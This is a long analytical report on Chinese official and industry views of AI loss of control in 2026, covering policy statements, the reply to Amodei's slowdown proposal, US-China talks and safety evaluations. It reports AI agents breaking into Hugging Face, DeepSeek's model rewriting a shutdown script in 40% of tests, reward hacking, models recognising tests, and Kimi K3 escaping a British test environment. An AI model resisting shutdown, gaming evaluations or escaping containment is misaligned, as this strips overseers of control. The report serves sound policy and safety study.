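Two days after the speech, the state news agency Xinhua published a commentary on its second point, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). The reporters warned that biased algorithms could widen the digital divide, that information cocoons could trap people in narrow views, and that abuse of data could violate privacy. They also wrote that China wanted to stop AI from going out of control and turning on human welfare, so they included the escape reading too. But they promised that none of this would shackle AI's development.

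Under the heading about human control, they cited as examples the amended Cybersecurity Law, the rules on synthetic media and generative AI, and ethical standards. Legislators and regulators wrote most of these to deal with harmful content, data leaks and network attacks. If these are examples of human control, the phrase largely means that the state has rules for AI.

A third meaning appeared the day before the speech, in an essay in the Party's main theory journal. Arcesati reads the essay as extending human control to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. People can lose this kind of control even when AI works as intended. For example, an official who approves every AI recommendation without reading it has given up control, a case that neither the escape reading nor the security reading covers.

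Later writers were more specific. Zhang Hongshi (2026) discussed Xi's speech in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, published in the People's Daily on 1 December. The article classes "system loss of control" as a derivative risk and lists it with malicious misuse as a possible cause of harm to public safety and ethics. Zhang wanted close monitoring, audit records and a human backstop for high-risk systems. Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences and does not speak for Xi, but the article shows what the Party's newspaper considered a sound interpretation. It accepts that AI could escape control but treats this as one of the risks to be managed in an orderly way.

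The engineers take the literal meaning more seriously. In *AI越界警示*, which Xinhua's website carried in October, Hu Naying (2026) wrote that recent incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone that it has a mind of its own. But when CAICT, where Hu is deputy head of safety governance at the AI institute, tried to reproduce the reported behaviour, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. Hu also warned that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for cutting its connection. Hu's usual term is "overstepping" (越界), which describes the conduct without implying that people have lost the ability to stop it.

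Foreign specialists disagree about how far the leadership has moved. Arcesati doubts that Xi's words show concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, gives more weight to where Xi placed AI safety in his remarks. She writes that leaders used to leave it until the end or mention it in passing. While Chinese models lagged behind, she adds, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, the leadership has more reason to worry about their behaviour and to sound responsible to foreign customers and governments. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

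### Chen Yixin's six threats

The most detailed statement by a senior leader is an article about security that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September in the CAC's magazine. Caixin's notice, *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), gives the title, which translates as "Comprehensively build an AI security barrier and promote the healthy and orderly development of AI". Chen's ministry is responsible for intelligence, counter-espionage and political security, so its minister would be expected to write about enemies.

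Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, translated the opening. Chen called AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new field of rivalry between major powers. He then summarised Xi's guidance on AI under eight headings, starting with AI's strategic importance, development policy and values. Under development policy, Chen called innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline. He then listed six threats, which the finance site 金融界 set out in Chinese in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (JRJ, 2026).

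| Threat | What Chen described | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" using AI |
| Cyberattack | Automated discovery of software flaws, and AI attacking systems that AI defends | Foreign states and groups with advanced models |
| Espionage and leaks | Spies harvesting data, Chinese users giving sensitive material to foreign products, insecure agent tools | Foreign agencies, careless users and poor software |
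| Unequal development | Blacklists, technology controls and closed systems | Governments with a lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions with no clear responsibility, outdated laws | AI's own properties and its use within China |
| Warfare | More precise sensing, judgement and strikes, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Rival armed forces |

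Most of the six threats concern foreign use of AI or foreign policy on AI. The entry on social governance comes closest to a fear of AI itself. In it, Chen worried that people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its decisions or tell who should be held responsible for them. Those are real problems of control, but they arise with systems that obey instructions. The word 失控 (loss of control) does not appear in JRJ's text of the six threats.

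Agent tools are a borderline case, because the owner of an agent could lose control of it to another person rather than to the agent itself. Chen singled out a tool that Chinese users call "Lobster", which became popular in the first half of 2026. He warned that outsiders could take over its permissions on a user's device.

In discussing cyberattacks, Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase, in which attackers can find flaws in bulk, link them together automatically and carry out complex break-ins with less skill and money. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

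Chen complained that these models are good at hacking, not that they disobey. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have been an example of disobedience, but the list of threats does not mention it. But a model that can break into a power company for a foreign government could also do so by itself while pursuing some other task, and the company would need much the same defences.

His ministry has also publicised the fear that AI itself could misbehave. Four days after the article, China News Service ran the headline *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (AI "hijacks" website and secretly builds "underground forum"; Ministry of State Security discloses details). The headline attributes this to the AI and mentions no foreign agent. The forum resembles the agents' message board in the July incident. The minister himself, however, gave far more space to foreign adversaries.

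*Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики* (Sizov, 2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, described opinion and cognitive warfare by hostile forces as Beijing's greatest concern. The report appears to be based on Bloomberg's. Chen did list political security first among the threats, but he wrote as the minister responsible for it. The industry ministry or the CAC might have chosen a different order.

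### The risk-control system Chen proposed

Chen called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Under the proposal, reported in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), government departments would coordinate more closely and carry out stronger security reviews. A supervision platform would monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and researchers would study major issues such as where the technology is heading. China would also put more work into basic theory, chips and software, and move faster on specific laws covering the research, development, use and oversight of AI.

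Some of these measures would help on either reading. A platform that spots unusual network activity could detect an AI agent acting on its own as well as a foreign hacker. A law covering research could apply to a dangerous model before its developer releases it, whereas product rules apply only after release. Chen also mentioned laws on AI seven weeks before the NDRC's briefing, so the agency was not alone in wanting them.

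Domestic chips would protect China from export controls and perhaps from hidden back doors, but an AI system that resists its operators could do so just as well on a Chinese chip. Chen's closing appeal against "hegemonism and technological barriers" doesn't address that risk either. China Daily's account includes no duty to keep a model interruptible and no test for whether a model deceives its developer. Chen may have left such technical matters to the CAC, whose magazine he was writing in. Even so, his proposals are much better suited to protecting China from foreign AI than to keeping people safe from AI itself.

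### Human control of weapons

In military affairs, Chinese leaders have been more precise about what humans must control. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The commitment covers only a decision, not every machine that influences it. An AI system could watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm is real and recommend a response without either government breaking the commitment, as long as a person gave the order. If the system were wrong, that person might have only a few minutes to find out. The leaders announced no way to verify each other's compliance.

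Both readings fit the Lima statement. A nuclear war started by a machine's mistake would literally be a loss of human control, even if the machine had no aims of its own. Preventing such a war is also an ordinary national security interest, which the two governments could share without agreeing about rogue AI.

China had earlier come closer to the escape reading in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper described "unacceptable" weapons as having five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to expand their abilities beyond human expectations. The features about stopping and learning resemble the international definition of loss of control. Critics of the Chinese position usually assume that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable. If so, an army could keep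 a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch.

China's remarks at the UN in 2026 were broader. In September, Sun Lei, its deputy permanent representative, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported. Both risks arise from how governments act toward one another. China made a similar request in its 2023 initiative, asking major powers in particular to be careful with military AI.

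Chen's article, published the same month, shows why caution is difficult. He wrote that whoever uses algorithms to achieve finer sensing, sounder judgement and more precise strikes will hold the initiative on the battlefield. An army can pursue all three and still require an officer to approve each strike, but much of the advantage comes from speed, and an army that fears a faster opponent will be tempted to give the officer less time to decide.

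## Why does Beijing reject calls to slow frontier AI development?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down and said a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wanted Washington to keep denying China advanced chips. Chinese state media and the Foreign Ministry replied within two days. They objected more to the terms of his proposal than to the idea that AI is dangerous.

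### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing frontier AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

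By "pacing" Amodei did not mean a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He thought that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to its models and training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
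- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

Amodei's plan brings China in at the last step. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that he asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. In effect, he was asking China to accept controls designed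 to keep it behind, and later to help slow everyone down.

### The official reply and the newspaper's

The Foreign Ministry's official reply was mild. At a regular press conference on 14 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. In the remarks Castillo and Chan quote, Guo did not say whether AI was advancing too fast, and he did not rule out China slowing down.

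The harsher language came from the state-run Global Times, which published a commentary on 13 September, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本*, that called the essay a "Cold War script". Stan's headline attributes the phrase to "Beijing", but a Global Times commentary is not a statement of government policy, even though the paper belongs to the Communist Party's press group.

The commentary accuses Amodei of wanting to cut off China's supplies first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. It objects to the ban on chips and equipment, to a crackdown on "distillation" (training a model on another model's output), and to measures against the theft of model weights. The last objection is odd, since keeping dangerous models away from thieves would also serve China's interests.

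The Global Times nevertheless accepts that fast-moving AI has brought a danger of loss of control (失控), which it calls a problem for all humanity. It argues that shutting China out would make that danger worse, because China is too large a supplier of AI for any plan to work without it. Amodei agrees that China's cooperation is needed but disagrees about how to get it.

TC260 published version 3.0 of its Framework on the day Guo spoke. The preface describes the same self-accelerating tendency that worries Amodei. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes researcher Gabriel Wagner as saying Amodei and the Chinese government have more common ground "than people might assume".

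Washington did not want a slowdown either. Castillo and Chan report that on 13 September President Trump played down calls for one and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing was therefore rejecting a company executive's plan that the American government had not adopted and seemed unlikely to adopt.

### Development and sovereignty

Chinese officials treat AI as a source of growth for the whole economy, and TC260's Framework calls innovation and development the "first priority". According to The News International, local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, and the authorities are urging manufacturers to digitalise. Slowing AI development would be hard to reconcile with these policies.

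Pacing, however, would slow the creation of more powerful models, not the use of existing ones. A mine that installs today's software next year would benefit from it whether or not a better model came out in the meantime. Much of China's plan is about using AI, so a slowdown at the frontier would set that plan back less than the slogan about development implies. It would still do some harm, as Amodei acknowledges. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

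Sovereignty is a harder objection to answer. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". The phrase is Su's, but Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning has said something close to it, calling China's AI the product of "self-reliance" in science and technology (quoted in Hu Xijin, *美方是真急了*, 2026).

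American policy in 2026 gave China practical reasons to want its own models, by showing that a country that depends on another's models can lose them at short notice. In *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a commentary in Science and Technology Daily, Hu Dingkun (2026) recalls that on 12 June the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models and temporarily barred all foreigners from using them. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted.

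Owning a model does not guarantee control over it, though, and an escaped foreign agent could still reach Chinese networks. Governments also often accept limits on their own weapons without giving up sovereignty. Xi did so on a small scale in 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Would a pause fix America's lead?

Amodei's words support the suspicion that it would. He promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and The News International quotes his aim of keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Anthropic had argued along similar lines in a 2026 paper on what the world might look like in 2028. In the paper's favourable scenario, the United States tightens export controls and defends its advantage in computing power. Safety talks with China are most likely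 to succeed in that same scenario, so a Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the talks would begin after China had lost the AI race.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, listed other grounds for distrust three days before Amodei's essay appeared. American security agencies had just accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. A deputy director of the CIA had said that private Chinese technology companies were legitimate targets for espionage. By Hu's account, a Washington think tank had also proposed that the United States consider striking Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach artificial general intelligence first. Hu concluded that China should not count on American restraint, and a more moderate official could agree, even though a think tank does not set policy. Hu is a combative columnist, but he also wrote that the two countries need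 to talk.

The wording of these calls did not help. A freelance policy adviser argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that it was unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

A verified freeze could suit whichever country is slightly behind, despite the charge that a pause would trap China in second place. If American laboratories really are using their models to speed up research, an unrestrained race may widen the gap. A freeze would appeal less to Chinese leaders who believe they are about to catch up. Wang Zhiyuan (2026) reports in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* that the best American model scored 1,503 on a popular ranking of chatbots and the best Chinese one 1,464. In a direct comparison, users would prefer the American model's answer only about 55% of the time. But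 the ranking measures which answers people like, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can conduct research or work alone for a day.

### Chip controls as a one-sided slowdown

Some analysts already regard US export controls as a form of pacing imposed on China alone, and events in November supported this view. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the improved relations between the two governments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), explains that one rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Amodei had asked for action on this remote-access loophole.

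Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

Supporters of the controls argue that the United States cannot safely slow down without a lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that it cannot simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape control and also seeking an overwhelming advantage in it. He asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant. The question applies equally to China, because winning the race would not protect either country from a system that nobody controls.

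Racing may also increase the danger directly, because a laboratory that fears losing has less time for tests and a stronger reason to explain away a bad result. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for overlooking the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke a response. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had concluded a year and a half earlier that the rational American response to China's progress was collaboration.

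Export controls also make an agreement to slow AI development harder to verify. Chips are among the few ingredients of AI that inspectors could count, so verification would probably depend on knowing where they are. A Chinese company that relies on smuggled chips, or on rented ones it does not want to disclose, has a reason to keep inspectors out.

### The case for open-weight models

Chinese officials and commentators present open-weight models as a public service. Hu Dingkun writes that China has never restricted any country's access to its models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep Chinese users out. He cites a report in the American magazine Foreign Policy that African developers commonly build systems for local languages on DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. On this view, a pause designed by companies that sell closed models would leave poorer countries dependent on a few American suppliers.

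The safety argument for openness has American supporters too. Huanqiu's *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who agrees that outside scrutiny makes models safer and adds that a world with a single model would have a single point of failure. Huang also has a commercial interest in openness, since Nvidia sells the hardware people need to run models themselves.

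Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Phoenix reports more than 600 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 170,000 models derived from them. Most of these are surely harmless, but the numbers show roughly how many copies a recall would have to reach.

Open weights would also complicate a slowdown, because outsiders could keep training a published model after its developer stopped. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, defends China's open-source approach in the Huanqiu article but concedes that it brings security risks, and he wants rules and cooperation to limit them.

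Whether the benefits outweigh the danger depends on how capable the model is. Openness is much easier to defend for a model that translates Swahili or finds bugs in a hospital's software than for one that can break into networks by itself, though the same model may have both kinds of ability. Beijing could continue to support open models and still set a level of capability above which developers must keep the weights private, but its published case for openness doesn't include one.

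### What China offers instead

China's alternative is international coordination without a limit on development. The NDRC's deputy head, Zhou Haibing, outlined this approach in June, according to National Business Daily's *中国将探索开展人工智能监管合作，共同防范人工智能安全风险* (2026). He said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China would train people in developing countries, promote open-source technology and "explore" cooperation between regulators.

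China has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization. Huanqiu reports that 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the founding agreement on 16 July, and others have joined since. The United States was not among the first signatories, which limits what the organisation can do about the most advanced American models.

In November, Wang Ruomeng called for vulnerability notices, risk warnings and joint emergency response, which could work even between rivals. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that its agents could escape a common type of test environment, a prompt notice would let American laboratories fix the weakness before their own agents escaped. Neither side would have to reveal its best model or delay a release.

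But a warning system helps only when somebody notices the problem and can still act. It would not stop developers from training a model they cannot control, and the UN has no inspectors who could enter a laboratory and check. Amodei's plan, by contrast, would put evaluators inside the companies and limit progress, but he has no obvious way to persuade China to accept either.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

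The two governments had started talking by the time the argument over Amodei's essay died down. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place during the latest round of trade talks in the United States. Xi was then in Washington on a state visit. On 26 September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up the incident channel.

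The two governments use different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's announcement still used "artificial intelligence".

Wang Zhiyuan traces the channel to a near miss in the spring. CNN reported on 18 September that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst saw that the intelligence was baseless. Wang infers the link from the timing, since the trade talks began two days after CNN's report, and neither government has confirmed the link. Even so, the story shows that such a channel might be for incidents like this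 one, in which the chatbot had not escaped anyone's control but people nearly acted on its mistake.

The governments would have to decide which incidents to report. A British research group, the CLTR, counted 306 cases of AI "loss of control" in July alone, by Wang's account. Reporting every case would mean about ten calls a day, but if only a catastrophe counted, the call might come too late. Wang writes that the two sides also disagreed over who would judge whether a threat to national security was serious, and that China was unwilling to let the United States define this alone.

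The clearest Chinese agenda for the November round came from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account of the state broadcaster. It proposed that the two sides first define "major risk" and decide which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control (失控). They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. This is commentary, though the account says it spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The article puts loss of control at the centre of the talks, but Wang Ruomeng's printed remarks a month later left the term out.

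### What happened in November?

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). It is less clear whether a separate session of the AI dialogue took place. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so the governments may count talks around the summit as the November round. But on 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still discussed what the dialogue should cover next, and a caption described the round as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December.

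Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed at the summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This American account describes a wider commitment than the one made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to glancing at a screen.

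BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. A news aggregator is weak evidence for a diplomatic agreement, and Trump's public remarks cast doubt on this one. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

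Before the summit, Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be the most useful result for preventing loss of control, but there is no public sign yet that it has happened. The incident channel was also unfinished two days before the leaders met, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

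### Is it inconsistent to accept the risk and refuse to slow down?

Not necessarily. A government can believe that AI may escape human control and still think that slowing down would not help, or would cost too much. Beijing's position makes sense if at least one of these claims is true:

- Safeguards can improve as quickly as models do, and warning signs will appear while people can still act on them.
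- A Chinese slowdown would achieve little because American companies would carry on.
- Falling behind the United States is more dangerous than the extra risk of losing control.

TC260 has itself weakened the first claim by warning that models can recognise tests and hide their abilities. Trump's statements make the second claim quite plausible, but it justifies only refusing to slow down unilaterally and gives China no reason to reject a slowdown that both countries could verify. To reject that, Beijing would need to believe the first claim or the third, and the third in effect assumes that American dominance would be worse than a danger the Framework links to human survival.

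Amodei's position also assumes that researchers would turn the extra time into better safeguards and that rivals outside the agreement would stay behind, and either assumption may be false. Hu Xijin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only a few months, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. A lead of a few months would run out before a delay that long ended. Amodei therefore needs either a much larger lead or China's agreement. Export controls might produce that lead, but they make agreement harder to get.

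Beijing's response to an offer of equal limits, with inspections on both sides and a freeze on new chip controls, would show whether it objects to slowing down or only to Amodei's terms. No American government has made such an offer. China could make it instead, but none of its proposals for the UN, the new organisation or the dialogue with Washington addresses the pace of development.

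## Does Chinese practice match the official language?

Chinese developers and institutes now test AI models for several of the behaviours that TC260's Framework describes, including resistance to shutdown. Some have published results that embarrass a Chinese company. But most of this work is voluntary, and the precautions developers have announced address hacking more often than AI escaping its operators' control.

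### An outside test of DeepSeek

On 26 November 2026, three weeks after the NDRC's press conference, the consultancy Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a safety evaluation that DeepSeek had paid for. According to the assessment, Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, the two sides agreed the fee beforehand, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings.

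The testers covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They ran the model with and without additional guardrails, which are safety controls placed around a model. They compared it with DeepSeek's previous version, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the loss-of-control tests, the model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long task. The testers also checked whether it would accept being switched off. Such tests usually give a model a task, let it discover that a script will shut it down before it finishes, and record whether it tampers with the script. DeepSeek's model rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

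These figures come from tests designed to elicit this behaviour, not from ordinary use. Still, Concordia AI found it in a leading Chinese model, whereas TC260 had cited only unnamed models.

The higher figure matters more for an open-weight model because anyone who runs a private copy can leave out the guardrails. When testers kept adjusting their jailbreaks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails also helped against these deliberate attacks, improving the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk.

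If a model often resists shutdown but can barely copy itself, its operator can still keep it from escaping by cutting the power. The worry is that a later version will resist as often and be better at copying itself.

Concordia AI also noticed that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown test as a test, which makes the 40% result harder to interpret. The model might have behaved better than it would in a real shutdown, making the figure too low, or treated the script as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve, making the figure too high. The testers advise caution and do not correct the figure. They also saw the model search directly for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment, though few of these shortcuts fully succeeded.

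The test design had two other limits. The testers used the model only through its online interface, without examining its internal workings. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the only American model in the comparison, so the finding that DeepSeek's dangerous abilities are below the state of the art depends heavily on that one model.

On 28 October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar findings from a Chinese safety group that may well have been Concordia AI. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

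No Chinese rule required DeepSeek to commission the test, and it may have done so partly because of European law. The title uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and the five areas tested closely match the four in the EU's Code of Practice, with biological and chemical risks counted separately. The European AI Office had also chosen Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what qualifies an outside evaluator. If DeepSeek was preparing for European regulators, the test is stronger evidence of EU influence than of Chinese government influence.

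### Z.AI's framework and its two-week delay

Also in November, Z.AI and Concordia AI published guidance for developers that release powerful models openly. This guidance is separate from TC260's Framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to consider where people will run a model, who might misuse it, what it can do once someone has removed its safeguards, and how much harm society can absorb. It argues that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

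Developers then place the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, they publish the weights with ordinary safety practices and documentation.
- In the yellow zone, they release the model in stages, or only to approved users, while they consider publishing the weights.
- In the red zone, they suspend the release and evaluate the model again.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they analyse because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this risk worse than keeping them private. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. But the guidance takes its red lines from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and those lines include loss of control, so a model that crossed one should still not be released.

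The reasoning is weaker than it looks, though. Tse and colleagues base much of their argument about misuse on the fact that a model cannot be recalled, but that would equally hinder the response to a model that resists its operators.

Tse and colleagues also recommend stricter tests than the one DeepSeek commissioned. They write that ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that auditors of open models need full access to the weights. They say testers should modify the model as an attacker would and see what it can then do. Several people who worked on the guidance also wrote the DeepSeek report, so they presumably knew how far the interface tests fell short.

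Z.AI had already tried a staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.AI announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last.

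A Chinese developer delayed a product for safety reasons, at some commercial cost, in the same summer that Chinese state media were attacking proposals for a general slowdown. The delay was only two weeks, and a patient attacker loses little by waiting that long. The developer said it was concerned about people misusing GLM-5.3, not about losing control of the model.

### Commitments from other companies

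In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed safety commitments on AI agents, drawn up under the AI Industry Alliance. The commitments have no legal force. They predate most of the Chinese alarm over the agent tool OpenClaw, so they were not simply a reaction to bad publicity. AI Safety in China reports that the alliance also tests cloud providers that host agents.

Other companies have taken smaller steps. AI Safety in China reported in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working to reduce "reward hacking" by agents. An agent hacks its reward when it gets a good score without properly doing the task, for example by altering the test that checks its code. Reward hacking is directly relevant to loss of control, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seem to have been looking for information about how the evaluation was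 scored.

For Alibaba and Moonshot, the most informative public evidence comes from outsiders. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises results from Concordia AI's risk monitor, which repeatedly tests models from many developers. Risk from the DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba Qwen model families spiked early and then fell in some areas, while risk from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed low throughout. The decline suggests that Chinese developers can reduce these risks while their models improve.

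### Kimi K3

In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British government test environment, as The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported.

The Chinese government does not appear to have responded publicly to the Kimi K3 case. The Reuters explainer that The Straits Times carried in September mentions the case and collects official Chinese statements on loss of control, but none are about Kimi K3. Chinese officials were more willing to talk about incidents elsewhere, as Wang Ruomeng did in November.

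Officials may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, but they may also have seen nothing to act on. The test was British, and no Chinese rule specifically requires a developer to report a model that exceeds its limits during an evaluation. Moonshot has since acted on a related risk. AI Safety in China reported on 29 October that Kimi had curbed cyber offence.

British and American government testers had assessed the model's hacking ability a few weeks earlier, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results. One measure was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the testers did not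 name.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 on TLO, a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if told to and given a way in. Real networks would be harder to attack, because TLO has no defenders, doesn't penalize setting off alarms, and was designed to include a path to the goal.

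The scores measure what Kimi K3 can do when a person orders an attack, so they don't show how likely it is to ignore its limits. The model had trailed its American rivals by a wide margin before it got past the British test environment, which suggests that a country cannot wait until its models are the best in the world to work on containment.

### Who tests models in China?

According to the Carnegie Endowment, China has had a self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes since February 2025. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name describes a research network and puts development before safety. In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. That made it a useful contact for foreign governments, but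 other organisations have done the detailed tests.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has done the most systematic work. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) assessed recent frontier models in seven areas, four of which bear closely on loss of control: uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. Each area had a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable outcomes.

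No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone. These results are more than a year old, and the models have changed a great deal since.

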